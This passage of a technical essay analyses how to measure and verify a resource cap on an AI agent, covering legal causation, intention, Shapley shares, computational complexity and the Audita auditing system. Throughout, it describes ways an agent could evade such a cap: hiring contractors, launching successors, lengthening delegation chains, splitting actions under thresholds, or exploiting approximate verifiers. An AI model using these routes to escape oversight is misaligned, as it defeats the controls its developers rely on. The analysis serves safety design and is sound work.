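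One sensible default is to count all resources held by the people the agent approaches against the agent's limit, except those the developer can show would have existed anyway. This gives the developer a reason to gather evidence rather than avoid it. The default suits only a cap on how much the agent adds to the world's stock of resources.

A smaller cap would be a poor substitute for this default, because it would reduce every agent's allowance to cover recruits that most agents may never approach. A ban on requesting unpaid resources would be more precise, because the recruit is the only source of uncertainty in the worked case. Without him, the ledger and the counterfactual charge for the whole policy are both 120.

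## How far down the chain the charge should run

Suppose the cap covers a whole year. In January the agent sells a market analysis to a small company, which profits from it and by autumn has rented 500 servers for its own business that it could not otherwise have afforded. Removing the agent's whole policy removes these servers too, so the counterfactual charge rises from 128 to 628. The sale is a but-for cause of the rentals, which makes it an actual cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The agent's Shapley share is 250 of the 500 servers, since both it and the company had to act, and that alone is well over the cap.

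These rules don't stop the charge at the company, because a structural causal model represents a person's decision with an equation like any other. Lawyers have long faced the same difficulty. According to *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry, courts in the English-speaking world usually ask first whether an act contributed to the outcome at all, and then whether it contributed in a way that makes the person responsible. The causal rules discussed so far cover only the first question, so a cap that uses them needs a separate decision about where the charge ends.

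### Another person's free choice

The charge could stop at the first free decision by somebody else. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known form. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) describes their view that ordinary people single out two sorts of things as causes, abnormal events and voluntary human acts. On their view, a "free deliberate and informed" act that exploits a situation someone else created breaks the causal connection with that person. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and as the flames are dying, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down, and the cause is the pouring of the petrol rather than the cigarette. If a light breeze had fanned the flames instead, the cigarette would still be the cause.

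English criminal law can strictly limit responsibility for results that depend on another person's free choice. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (WLR Daily, 2007), the House of Lords held that a person who helps to supply an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if the user, a fully informed and responsible adult, freely takes the drug and dies.

There is a good case for ending the charge here. The company's 500 servers no longer count, because its managers chose to rent them. The agent can talk to people without using up its cap, and an auditor doesn't have to work out what anyone would have done otherwise. A human contractor can also refuse or report a suspicious order, which provides some protection that a successor program may not.

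In the worked case, though, the contractor and the recruit both chose freely, so only the agent's 40 units and the successor's 50 count. The charge is 90, and the agent stays within the cap. The charge would still be 90 if the contractor had rented 5,000 servers. Hiring people then becomes the easiest way around the cap, and the agent doesn't need to hide what it is doing.

A formal model can represent this legal doctrine, but not in a way that settles the contractor's case. In Halpern's example, Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, her spill is a cause of the fire, but if he throws the cigarette in maliciously, the law no longer treats her as a cause. Halpern says a ranking of worlds by normality can capture the difference. A contractor who fills an order is doing what contractors normally do, so a rule based on abnormality would probably keep his 30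 units in the charge. Hart and Honoré's principle would remove them because, as Summers points out, even a natural and probable free act can displace an earlier cause.

### Pressure, deception and payment

English criminal law does not treat every human act as free, making exceptions for young and vulnerable people, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. *Causation in the Law* discusses a government department that takes young offenders to the seaside, where they vandalise some yachts. If the department had drugged, hypnotised or deceived them, a criminal court would regard them as its "innocent agents" and hold it directly responsible, much as if it had used a machine.

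Suppose the agent had falsely told the recruit that his servers would run a hospital's computers. His choice would then have been uninformed, and his units would count again. The total would be 98 if the cap limits what the agent adds to the world's stock, and 110 if it limits what serves the agent's ends. A verifier that applies this exception must judge whether the agent's messages are true and whether they omit anything the listener needed to know.

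Pressure is easier to describe than to measure. One possible measure comes from robotics. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, score how far one agent restricts another's movements:

restriction = (options if the first agent had behaved as expected − options it actually left) ÷ options if it had behaved as expected

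In their work, an option is an acceleration that doesn't lead to a collision, and a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path gets a positive score. By analogy, an agent whose threats leave a person with two acceptable choices out of ten would score 0.8. But a generous payment adds a choice and a lie removes none, so of these three ways of getting somebody to act, the score would detect only threats.

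Hart and Honoré also say that legal and moral obligations can make an act less than free. This makes the contractor's case ambiguous, because he chose to accept the order but was then obliged to fill it. His 30 units count if we consider the rental, but not if we consider his acceptance of the order.

Payment is a separate case, because a hired killer acts freely but courts still hold his employer responsible. *Causation in the Law* explains that the killer is the principal and the employer an accomplice, whose responsibility derives from the killer's act. It also suggests, more generally, that people bear more of the risk of what they give others a *reason* to do than of what they merely give them an *opportunity* to do.

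This seems the most useful of the legal distinctions for a cap. The agent gave the contractor money and the recruit an argument, and both are reasons to rent servers for its project, so the charge returns to 128. The company got an opportunity to grow but no particular reason to spend its profits on servers, so its 500 are not counted. The distinction still leaves a gap, because an agent could give money to a sympathiser without asking for anything, knowing that he already wants to rent servers for its project.

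### What the agent could foresee

The specification could instead charge the agent for whatever its own model predicted, which would include the gift to the sympathiser. An agent can't plan to get round a cap by a route it doesn't foresee, and penalising it for a customer's unexpected success seems to serve little purpose. Courts apply a similar rule, remoteness of damage, under which a person is not normally responsible for types of outcome that nobody could have foreseen.

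But an agent with a poor model gets a lower charge. If it had predicted that the successor would rent 20 servers instead of 50, its total would be 40 + 20 + 30 + 8 = 98, and it would pass even though the successor still held all 50. The degree of blame has the same problem when it relies on the agent's own beliefs, and the solution is again to use the world model.

Foreseeability does little to limit how far the charge runs once the predictions come from the world model. A verifier that approves actions in advance can charge only for what its model predicts, and a careful model will assign some probability to a customer growing rich. The specification therefore needs a probability threshold, but thresholds fail when the agent repeats an action many times. Suppose the agent sells to 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of growing enough to rent 500 more servers. With a threshold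 of 5 per cent, no single sale adds anything to the charge, yet the expected result of all the sales is about 5,000 extra servers.

Foreseeing an outcome is also different from foreseeing how it comes about. In an example from *Causation in the Law*, a man stabs another, who drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. Courts consider separately whether drowning was a foreseeable type of death and whether the collapse was extraordinary enough to break the causal chain. Suppose the successor's rental fails, but a data centre gives it 50 servers through a clerical error. The agent foresaw the 50 servers but not the error. A cap limits what exists at the end, so the servers should count, and a specification that copied the test for extraordinary events would wrongly leave them out.

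### Whether the resources were an aim

Intention is a narrower test than foresight, because an agent can foresee many effects that it isn't trying to bring about. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent that maximises expected utility. The basic idea is that an agent acting in order to affect an outcome would have no reason to act if that outcome were already settled the way it wanted.

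An agent can also have two aims, either of which would be enough to make it act. In their example, Louis plants a bomb under a lunch table because he wants both of the people there to die. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, so considering one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. The definition therefore fixes several outcomes together. An agent intends to affect the outcomes *O* by an act *a* if there is a set *O′*, which includes *O*, such that

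expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with O′ fixed at the values that a would give it

and no smaller part of *O′* has this property. The alternatives come from a *reference set*, which the modeller chooses. This is only the first of two steps, since a surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether he lived but did not intend his death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not apply the definition to resources, but it gives sensible results in simple cases. Suppose the agent values each server on its project at 1, and writing to the recruit lowers its utility by 1. Persuading him brings 20 servers and a utility of 19. If he were going to supply the 20 servers anyway, the agent would get 20 by staying silent, so under the definition it intends to affect his holdings. Now suppose the agent earns a fee worth 10 for the market analysis, writing it takes 1 unit of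 utility, and the agent has no interest in the company's servers. It would still do the work if the 500 servers were guaranteed, because it would otherwise lose the fee, but it would skip the work if the fee were guaranteed. The servers were therefore a by-product of its pursuit of the fee, and the agent is not charged with them, which is the result most people would want.

It is harder to decide whether to charge for servers that the agent needs only as a means. Suppose the agent launches the successor to finish an analysis. Finishing it is worth 10 to the agent, launching the successor subtracts 1, and the agent cares about nothing else. If any 50 servers would be enough to finish the analysis, fixing the number of servers at 50 would make the launch unnecessary, so under the definition the agent intends to affect that number. If the job also needs the successor's program, 50 servers without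 the launch are worth nothing to the agent. Under the definition, the agent then intends to finish the analysis but not to affect the number of servers. Leaving out the successor's 50 units lowers the charge from 128 to 78, although the plan needs the servers in both cases.

The choice of reference set can also remove a charge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who chooses a job that would impress his girlfriend over one with the same salary that would please his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the salary anyway. An agent that picks the faster of two contractors, each of whom would rent 30 servers, could similarly claim that it intended only the speed. The specification should rule this out by making inaction the alternative,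 as it must for the baseline.

The more basic objection to using intention as a cut-off is that servers gathered as a by-product work just as well as servers gathered on purpose. If the worry is what the agent or its successor could do with 5,000 servers, it doesn't matter whether the agent meant to get them. To apply the test, a developer also needs the agent's utility function, which they may not know. Intention therefore seems better suited to adding charges than to removing them. For instance, it could justify a charge in the case of the gift to the sympathiser, where the agent gave him no new reason to act but was plainly after the servers.

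### Distance in time or in steps

A long delay, or a long series of other people's decisions, is perhaps the most natural reason to leave out the company's 500 servers. Either is easy to audit with a calendar or a list of intermediaries. But a fixed time limit misses a dormant successor, just as a short rollout does. A gradual discount avoids the abrupt cutoff but is also easy to evade.

Suppose the charge starts from what a holder actually has and falls by 10 per cent for each step between the agent and that holder. In the worked case, the agent's own 40 units are charged in full, and the other three holdings, each one step away, are charged at 90 per cent. The agent can reduce the charge on those three by passing its instructions through other programs, which adds steps.

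| Steps to each holder | Successor's 50 | Contractor's 30 | Recruit's 20 | Total with the agent's 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 27 | 18 | 130 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 24.3 | 16.2 | 121 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 17.7 | 11.8 | 99 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 75 |

With five steps the agent complies, though all 140 servers still exist. A steeper discount makes compliance even easier. At 40 per cent per step, the total is exactly 100 with no extra programs.

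If only human decisions count as steps, the agent can't reduce the charge by adding programs to the chain. The successor's 50 units then count in full, and with a 10 per cent discount for each human decision, the total is 90 + 27 + 18 = 135. The agent could still lengthen the chain by having its contractor hire subcontractors. If the discount is 100 per cent, the total is 90 again, so ending the charge at the first free choice is the extreme case of this rule.

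Predictions get worse with every step, but that doesn't justify a discount. Worse predictions make the number of servers more uncertain, not smaller, and a cautious verifier should respond to uncertainty by charging more. Legal practice also offers little support for a discount. According to *Causation in the Law*, common-law courts usually treat the size of a causal contribution as a threshold, not a scale.

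### How people judge delegated acts

Experiments give some support to Hart and Honoré's account of ordinary judgement. McClure and others, whose work Summers reviews, tested versions of the bracken fire. Participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to wind that did the same. Later studies found that people preferred voluntary causes to physical ones even when both were equally likely to produce the outcome. People also seem to require that the act be informed. When Summers wrote, nobody had tested whether the act must be free of pressure, and studies of whether the person must intend the consequences had contradictory results.

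*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports laboratory experiments in which participants could choose a fair allocation, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice to someone else. A punishment option then showed whom people held responsible. Delegating shifted responsibility, and the prospect of shifting it could be a strong motive for delegating. A simple measure of responsibility also predicted punishment better than measures based on dislike of inequality or on reciprocity.

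These findings suggest a problem with basing a cap on ordinary judgement. If people excuse an agent that lets a contractor do the acquiring, a charge based on their judgements will tend towards 90. During training, human raters might also be more lenient about servers that an agent obtained through somebody else, and so reward it for delegating. However, none of these experiments involved an AI agent delegating, and people might be less forgiving of a program than of a person.

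Ordinary judgements of cause also depend on existing rules. Summers describes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she needs one. Both usually take pens, but only assistants are allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. Some psychologists think this is because breaking a rule makes it easier to imagine the person acting otherwise, while others think people first blame the professor and then call him the cause.

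On either explanation, designing a cap by asking people what an agent caused would be circular, because they would be more likely to name the agent if the specification already forbade what it did. Summers makes a related point, that we can't infer how judges should make causal judgements from how people make them without a further argument about what the law ought to do. A developer could use surveys to learn whether users will find a charge fair, or how a jury might see a breach, but not whether 30 servers in a contractor's account are dangerous.

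### Which error costs more

Charging too much blocks useful work, and charging too little defeats the cap. A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a disputed server is one the cap is meant to count. Let *M* be the cost of missing such a server and *W* the cost of wrongly charging for one that should not count. Charging for the server is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when

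p > W ÷ (M + W)

If missing a server is as bad as wasting a unit of allowance, the agent should be charged for any server that more likely than not should count toward the cap. If missing a server is 99 times as bad, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the company's servers will end up working for the agent, the charge should include them only if missing a server is more than 49 times as bad as wasting a unit.

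This assumes that *p* stays the same once the agent knows the rule, which it won't if the agent plans ahead. Under a rule that stops at any free human choice, an agent looking for more servers will hire contractors, and the servers they rent become much more likely to be ones the cap was meant to cover. It is safer to stop at a point the agent would find hard to exploit. Making a customer rich and hoping that he helps later is a slow and unreliable way to get servers. If he does lend the agent 50 of his 500, they appear in its own account, so the direct count includes them. But a successor that shares the agent's goal never has to hand anything back, so the direct count would never include its servers.

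One could also let the charge itself depend on the cost of holding back. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this for blame. They take the amount by which an act made the bad outcome more likely than an alternative would have, and reduce it if the alternative was more costly to the agent:

blameworthiness = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

The number *N* sets how much the cost matters, and the final score is the highest result among the alternatives. If a message raises the chance of a breach by 0.5, and silence would cost an extra 20 with *N* at 100, the score is 0.5 × (1 − 20/100) = 0.4. Discounting for cost is reasonable for blame, since few people would condemn someone for refusing to give up his life to save another. In a cap, the same discount would give the largest allowance to the agent with the most valuable job, although its servers would be no less dangerous.

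The developer should preferably consider the harm from blocking work when choosing the stopping point, before the agent runs. For a supervised assistant that sells market analyses and can do little harm with extra servers, *M* may not be much larger than *W*. The charge can stop at opportunities and cover only what the agent gave others a reason to acquire. For an agent that might use a hidden store of servers to escape control, *M* could be thousands of times larger, so the developer should accept a charge that runs much further down the chain, even if it blocks most of the agent's trade. People who agree on every causal fact in the worked case can still disagree about the charge if they disagree about which kind of agent they have.

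## What the calculation costs and what records it needs

Once a developer has chosen a counting rule and a stopping point, somebody still has to calculate the charge. An auditor can do so at the end of the period, when the orders, launches and messages have all happened. A verifier has to do so before the agent acts, while many runs are still possible. Let *M* be the causal model and *u* the values of its exogenous variables. The two tasks are then:

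judgement afterwards: charge(M, u) ≤ cap, for the actual M and u

proof beforehand: charge(M, u) ≤ cap, for every M and u that the world model allows

If the world model supplies probabilities, the verifier can instead prove that the probability of exceeding the cap is at most a small ε, but it still has to account for every run.

To find the charge for the agent's whole policy in the worked case, an auditor solves the equations twice, with the agent and without it, and subtracts. If 20 yes-or-no facts are still unknown beforehand, such as whether the recruit has a private plan, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible runs, each needing two solutions. Every further unknown doubles the number. A verifier can often rule out many runs at once, but no known method does so quickly for every model. The equations could make a breach depend on any logical formula, so a general method would also have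 to prove quickly that a formula is never true, which is a famously hard problem.

The verifier has an advantage because it needs only an upper bound. For instance, a closed list of accounts with a fixed total limit provides one without any search.

A specification can also pass formal verification "vacuously", meaning that part of it has no bearing on the result. Chockler reports that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed this way when IBM's engineers first ran formal verification on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. A limit on what successors may rent would pass vacuously if the world model contained no way to launch a successor. Engineers test for this by replacing part of the specification with "false" and checking whether the specification still passes.

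### How hard causation is to decide

Rules that use actual causation can take a lot of computation even for one finished run, because they require a search for contingencies. Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes answer, and in *co-NP* if it can quickly check the evidence for a no. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, and every known method for solving them can take exponentially long. In the harder class Σ₂ᴾ, checking the evidence for a yes can itself mean ruling out exponentially many counterexamples. A problem in Dᴾ combines an NP question with a co-NP question, and its answer is yes only if both answers are yes. D₂ᴾ is defined the same way, with Σ₂ᴾ in place of NP.

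*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) classifies the computational complexity of the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition and reports earlier results by Eiter and Lukasiewicz for the 2001 version. Halpern classifies the complexity of his modified version.

| Definition | Variables with two values | Variables with any number of values | Reported by |
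|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Aleksandrowicz and colleagues |
| Updated (2005) | D₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete | Aleksandrowicz and colleagues |
| Modified (2015) | Dᴾ-complete | Dᴾ-complete | Halpern |

The modified definition is easier to check because variables in the contingency must keep their actual values. Given a proposed contingency and an alternative action, solving the equations once shows whether the outcome disappears. The co-NP part comes from the minimality condition, which requires ruling out every smaller cause. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) instead lists the modified definition as NP-complete for two-valued variables. The two statements may concern different questions, because a single-act cause is automatically minimal, which leaves only the NP part.

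For a cap, the difference between proving a yes and proving a no matters more than the names of the classes. To show that the contractor's 30 units count against the agent, an auditor needs only one contingency, in which tomorrow's order is held at zero. To show that the recruit adds no more than 8, the auditor has to exclude every contingency that would add more. Proving that an agent breached its cap can therefore be much easier than proving that it didn't. A verifier has to clear plans, so it must exclude every such contingency on every run.

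A laptop can easily check all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of twelve actions. If each action can belong to the cause, the contingency or neither, there are 3¹² = 531,441 arrangements, and more if an action has several alternatives. With 40 actions, there are about 12 billion billion (3⁴⁰) arrangements.

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires finding the size of the smallest contingency as well as showing that one exists. Repeated halving can find the size, by asking first whether half the variables are enough, then a quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer. With 1,000 variables, this takes about ten questions. But these questions are no easier than deciding causation, and Chockler calls the full calculation intractable for all but very small systems.

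Exact Shapley shares have a similar problem, because the formula uses the number of units that every possible group would gather. The four parties in the worked case form 16 groups, counting the empty one, but 40 agents form about 1.1 trillion. At a million groups per second, evaluating them all would take nearly 13 days, and a proof made beforehand would have to repeat the work for every run. If the outcome is a breach, an agent's share is a weighted count of the groups it would push over the cap by joining. Such counting problems belong to a class called #P, and textbooks show that computing exact Shapley shares is among the hardest problems in that class, even for a simple weighted vote.

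Some models avoid this growth. The worked case needed no list of groups, because each batch of servers had a fixed set of necessary parties who could share it equally. The same method would work for 40 agents, but not if one contractor could replace another, because the batch would then have no fixed set of necessary parties.

### What the shortcuts give up

The cheapest way to estimate a Shapley share is to draw random orders of joining and average what the agent adds. A standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding gives a sufficient number of draws:

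number of orders = R² × ln(2/α) ÷ (2 × t²)

Here *R* is the range of amounts the agent can add, *t* is the tolerated error, and α is the chance of a larger error. If the agent can add between 0 and 140 units, about 52,000 orders give its share to within one unit with 99 per cent probability. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so 40 agents need no more orders than four. The estimate could still be off by more than *t*, but that risk seems acceptable for judging a finished run unless the charge is very close to the cap.

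Sampling is much weaker as advance proof that an agent will stay within the cap. If one run in a thousand breaches the cap, a verifier that tries 100 random runs will see no breach about 90 per cent of the time. About 3,000 runs without a breach would justify 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below one in a thousand. This assumes that the sampled runs follow the real probabilities, but an agent that plans ahead may deliberately bring about a rare run.

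One can also limit the size of the search. Triantafyllou and colleagues did this in their card games by limiting cause and contingency together to four actions, which leaves 793 of the 4,095 non-empty subsets of 12 actions. Chockler describes a threshold on responsibility that makes the calculation manageable for real systems. With 100 two-valued variables, ignoring degrees of responsibility below 1/3 leaves only the 5,051 contingencies of at most two changes. This threshold keeps the most influential causes and drops the weak ones. Under the count that includes frozen variables, an agent with fourteen planned repeat orders has a degree of 1/15, so the threshold would remove its charge for the contractor.

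IBM's RuleBase, a hardware verification tool, accepts a different error. When a design fails a test, RuleBase marks the causes on a diagram of the failed run. Finding the exact set of causes would be too slow for interactive use, so the tool finds an approximate set in one pass through the run. According to Chockler, this set matches the exact one on all but contrived examples. The approximation works very well for debugging, since circuits aren't designed to mislead the tool, but an agent trying to get round a cap might produce the contrived examples on which the tool fails.

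A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can give an exact answer without using probabilities. The verifier writes the equations, the charge and the cap as one formula that is true only when a breach occurs. The solver then either finds a run with a breach or proves that none exists, but it may not finish in any useful time. Engineers therefore often limit the search to a fixed number of steps, and the proof then doesn't cover a successor that stays dormant for longer.

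The remaining option is to restrict the model. A *fault tree* is a diagram of how component failures combine, through "and" and "or" gates, to make a whole system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* proves that causation in such a tree can be decided in polynomial time under the modified definition, although the problem remains NP-complete under both older ones. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) helps explain why. It proves that freezing variables at their actual values makes no difference in a *monotone* model, where more of any input never gives less of any output. A cause in such a model is a smallest set of acts whose removal prevents the outcome.

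The two disputed holdings in the worked case do not fit a monotone model, because today's order prevents tomorrow's and the agent's message stops the recruit from carrying out his private plan. A fault tree could represent the case only by leaving out these two preventions, which make the case difficult.

### Why behaviour does not settle the counterfactual

A fast calculation still needs the right equations, and observations may not determine them. For the contractor who has an even chance of renting 30 servers whether or not it receives an order, observations are consistent with an expected charge anywhere from 0 to 30 servers. More data would only make the estimates of the two probabilities more precise. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that experiments don't solve this problem for their agent-specific effects either. An experimenter can't both place and withhold an order with the same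 contractor on the same morning.

They obtain a single answer by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and each variable has one hidden noise term, which stands for everything left to chance. Whatever the other inputs are, a higher noise term is assumed never to give a lower value. The contractor's noise term can be a random number between 0 and 1, with his possible rentals ordered as 0 and then 30. He rents with probability one-half in both situations, so in both he rents when the number is above one-half. The same number applies to both situations, so he would have rented anyway, and the charge is zero.

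Now suppose the order raises the chance of a rental from 20 to 90 per cent. Under noise monotonicity, the probability that he would not have rented without the order, given that he did rent, is (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ 0.9, or about 78 per cent. The expected charge is then about 23 units. Without the assumption of noise monotonicity, the expected charge could be as high as 27 units.

For a yes-or-no choice like this, noise monotonicity always gives the lowest charge the probabilities permit, because it assumes that the agent's act changed as few decisions as possible. It is therefore a poor default for a cap. A cautious verifier would use the highest charge they permit, which is 27 units here and 30 in the even-chance case.

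Nobody can refute the assumption with records of behaviour either. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that every decision process of the kind they study has a noise-monotonic model with the same probabilities, whatever ordering of the values is chosen. The ordering is natural for a number of servers but arbitrary for a choice among suppliers. Wrong orderings caused the large errors in their network simulation, though reversing the correct ordering caused relatively little error.

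For the simulated card games, Triantafyllou and colleagues used *Gumbel-max* models instead. Such a model scores each option by adding a random amount to the logarithm of its probability, then selects the option with the highest score. The random amounts come from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. To work out a counterfactual, one keeps the random amounts that fit the actual choice and changes the probabilities.

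These models satisfy *counterfactual stability*, which means a person switches to another option only if the change made that option relatively more likely. The contractor's probabilities are the same with and without the order, so he never switches and the charge is again zero. The property is sensible, but Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that it does not determine every counterfactual by itself. A Gumbel-max model gives a single answer only because the modeller has chosen a particular form of randomness. Beckers's independence assumption gives a charge of 15 for the same contractor.

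An auditor can avoid the problem with a program that can be rerun, but not with the recruit. With the successor's code, inputs and random seeds, the auditor can delete one message, restart the program and count the servers it rents.

### Signed messages and replay

*Audita*, the system that Du and Chen built at Duke University, combines a protected record with a causal calculation. It works in four steps:

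1. Every message between agents carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect its author commits to. At regular intervals a recorder seals the messages with a code computed from all of them, so that any later alteration shows.
2. A *production test* asks whether each message's promised effect occurred and contributed to the outcome. If the other company's order reaches a contractor who has already filled the agent's, the late order fails this test.
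3. The system looks for causes among the remaining messages with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Each cause gets a grade of 1 divided by the number of variables in the cause and contingency together, and a party's grade is the highest among the causes it takes part in.
4. The system removes each proposed cause, runs the agents again, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.

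A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, also counts as a variable, so a party can be a cause by omission. The verdict on each party then covers the four legal elements of negligence: what duties it had, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted.

The guarantees hold under three assumptions. The system must be able to rerun the agents exactly, which requires fixed model weights, fixed seeds and one replay at a time. All influence between parties must pass through the recorded channel. Nobody may steal a signing key, though the key holders themselves may be malicious. If exact replay is impossible, as with most commercial models, Du and Chen use statistics instead. With 100 replays each way and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires the observed risk to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the margin.

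If somebody deletes a message, the system reports a range of grades instead of one number. Suppose two agents sent the contractor the same order and one order is missing from the record. The remaining order may have been a joint cause or the only one, so its grade lies between 1/2 and 1. Multiplying the contractor's 30 servers by this grade gives a charge of 15 to 30 units. Du and Chen use the lower figure to protect the accused. A cap should normally use the higher one, although a rival could then raise an agent's charge by destroying evidence.

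Colluding parties can raise an innocent party's causal score, so Audita calls a party culpable only if its own signed messages also breach one of its registered duties. This rule protects an agent from unjust punishment, but it can't be used to set the charge, because the relevant duty is to stay within the cap, and the charge must be known before anyone can tell whether the agent has breached that duty.

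Audita applies to events, and Du and Chen exclude harms that build up without crossing a threshold. A breach of the cap qualifies because it crosses a threshold. In the worked case, the agent's grade for the breach is 1, which identifies the agent as a cause but does not give a number of units.

One could get a number by asking about each unit separately, but a model built only from recorded messages would omit the recruit's private plan. Such a model gives him no servers without the agent's message, so the charge is 140. For the contractor, a meter would have to hold fixed during the replay the fact that the agent sends nothing tomorrow. Otherwise, the agent's backup plan would again remove the charge.

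### The benchmark results

Du and Chen tested Audita on two kinds of failure. In the first, language models acting as a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a checker answered school mathematics problems, and the researchers introduced faults into three sets of 480 cases. In the second, CulpaBench, simulated robots have accidents whose structures come from 42 public accident reports. The error in the table is the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility.

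| Method | Error on mathematics failures | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked who was at fault, whole log at once | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without the duty test | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 | not given |

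The correct degrees in CulpaBench come from the same theory of causation and duty that Audita applies, so the perfect score shows only that the software applies the theory correctly. It does not test whether the theory is right. The mathematics test has a similar bias. With the weakest of three language models, the Shapley value also had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

The control cases are stronger evidence against just asking a language model who is at fault. Du and Chen included 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita blamed nobody in any of them, while the language models blamed somebody every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. In another test, they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the registered duties. This reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases, so whoever writes the duties has a great deal of control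 over the verdict.

The exact search also becomes slow with fairly few candidate messages. The first four times below are Du and Chen's measurements, and the last three are extrapolated from their trend, in which each extra candidate message roughly doubles the time.

| Candidate messages | Time for one query |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 0.92 seconds |
| 12 | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 62 seconds |
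| 20 | about 66 minutes |
| 30 | about 47 days |
| 40 | about 130 years |

Du and Chen put the practical limit at about eight candidates if the answer is needed within a second. An auditor with a week could handle perhaps 27. The production test removes some messages before the search begins, but if an agent spread its acquisitions over hundreds of messages that all took effect, too many would remain for an exact answer.

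### Working from an ordinary log

Most existing systems have only ordinary logs, with no signatures and no way to rerun the agents. *Who&When* is a benchmark of 184 such logs from failed multi-agent runs. The task is to name the agent at fault and the decisive step. Du and Chen report that the best methods in the original study correctly identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model from 2024, and added a version of Audita that only reads the log.

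| Method | Correct agent, per cent | Correct step, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original study | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Whole log at once | 41.3 | 25.5 |
| One step at a time | 51.1 | 30.4 |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 41.8 | 33.7 |
| Audita, reading the log only | 40.8 | 32.1 |

The newer accuracy figures are about twice as high for identifying the decisive step, but no better for identifying the agent. The repeat used a model from 2024, so it provides little evidence of how well the strongest systems of 2026 would do. Without replay, Audita has no advantage over the language models. The benchmark's answers may also be incomplete, because they blame only one agent in each log. In 58.7 per cent of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate the others said nothing about the decisive error and was not blamed. At these accuracies, a meter that relied on the log alone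 would attribute resources to the wrong agent about half the time.

According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a log can support a sound verdict only if it is trustworthy and shows what the agents did, in what context, whether this complied with policy and who was responsible. The paper proves that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it lists. For example, if a log listed every server rental but omitted who asked for it, an auditor could count the servers but could not apply any rule that distinguishes the agent's contractor from a stranger. The verdict should then be "undecidable", which a cautious specification would treat as a breach.

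Keeping better records takes little time compared with analysing them. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident entries added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They rank the protection of records in four levels: none, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, entries chained together so that a change to one shows in the rest, and signed entries that an outsider can verify. Few existing systems offer much protection. Nian and colleagues counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects.

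Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want systems to keep a continuous record of who contributed what to an outcome. They define a party's causal contribution as the counterfactual difference in the probability of a harm, rather than in a number of servers. They call this contribution a "theoretical anchor", not a directly observed quantity, and suggest approximating it from logs, permissions, replays and controlled experiments. Better logs provide evidence for the counterfactual, but someone still has to model what would have happened without the party.

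The records needed for a cap therefore depend on the counting rule.

| Rule | Records an auditor needs for one finished run |
|---|---|
| Direct count | The agent's own account |
| Ledger of contracts | Contracts, payments and the acquisitions made under them |
| Counterfactual difference | All relevant holdings, plus evidence of what each party would otherwise have done |
| Actual cause or degree of responsibility | The same, plus the timing of acts and who responded to whom |
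| Shapley share | The same as for the counterfactual difference, plus what every group of parties could have gathered alone |

Evidence about what people would otherwise have done is the hardest to collect. A signed lease can show that the recruit planned to rent 12 servers, but a plan he kept to himself leaves no record. He may also rent from companies that have no reason to share their records with the auditor. A complete record of persuasion would include all the agent's conversations, and many of the people it talks to would object to that.

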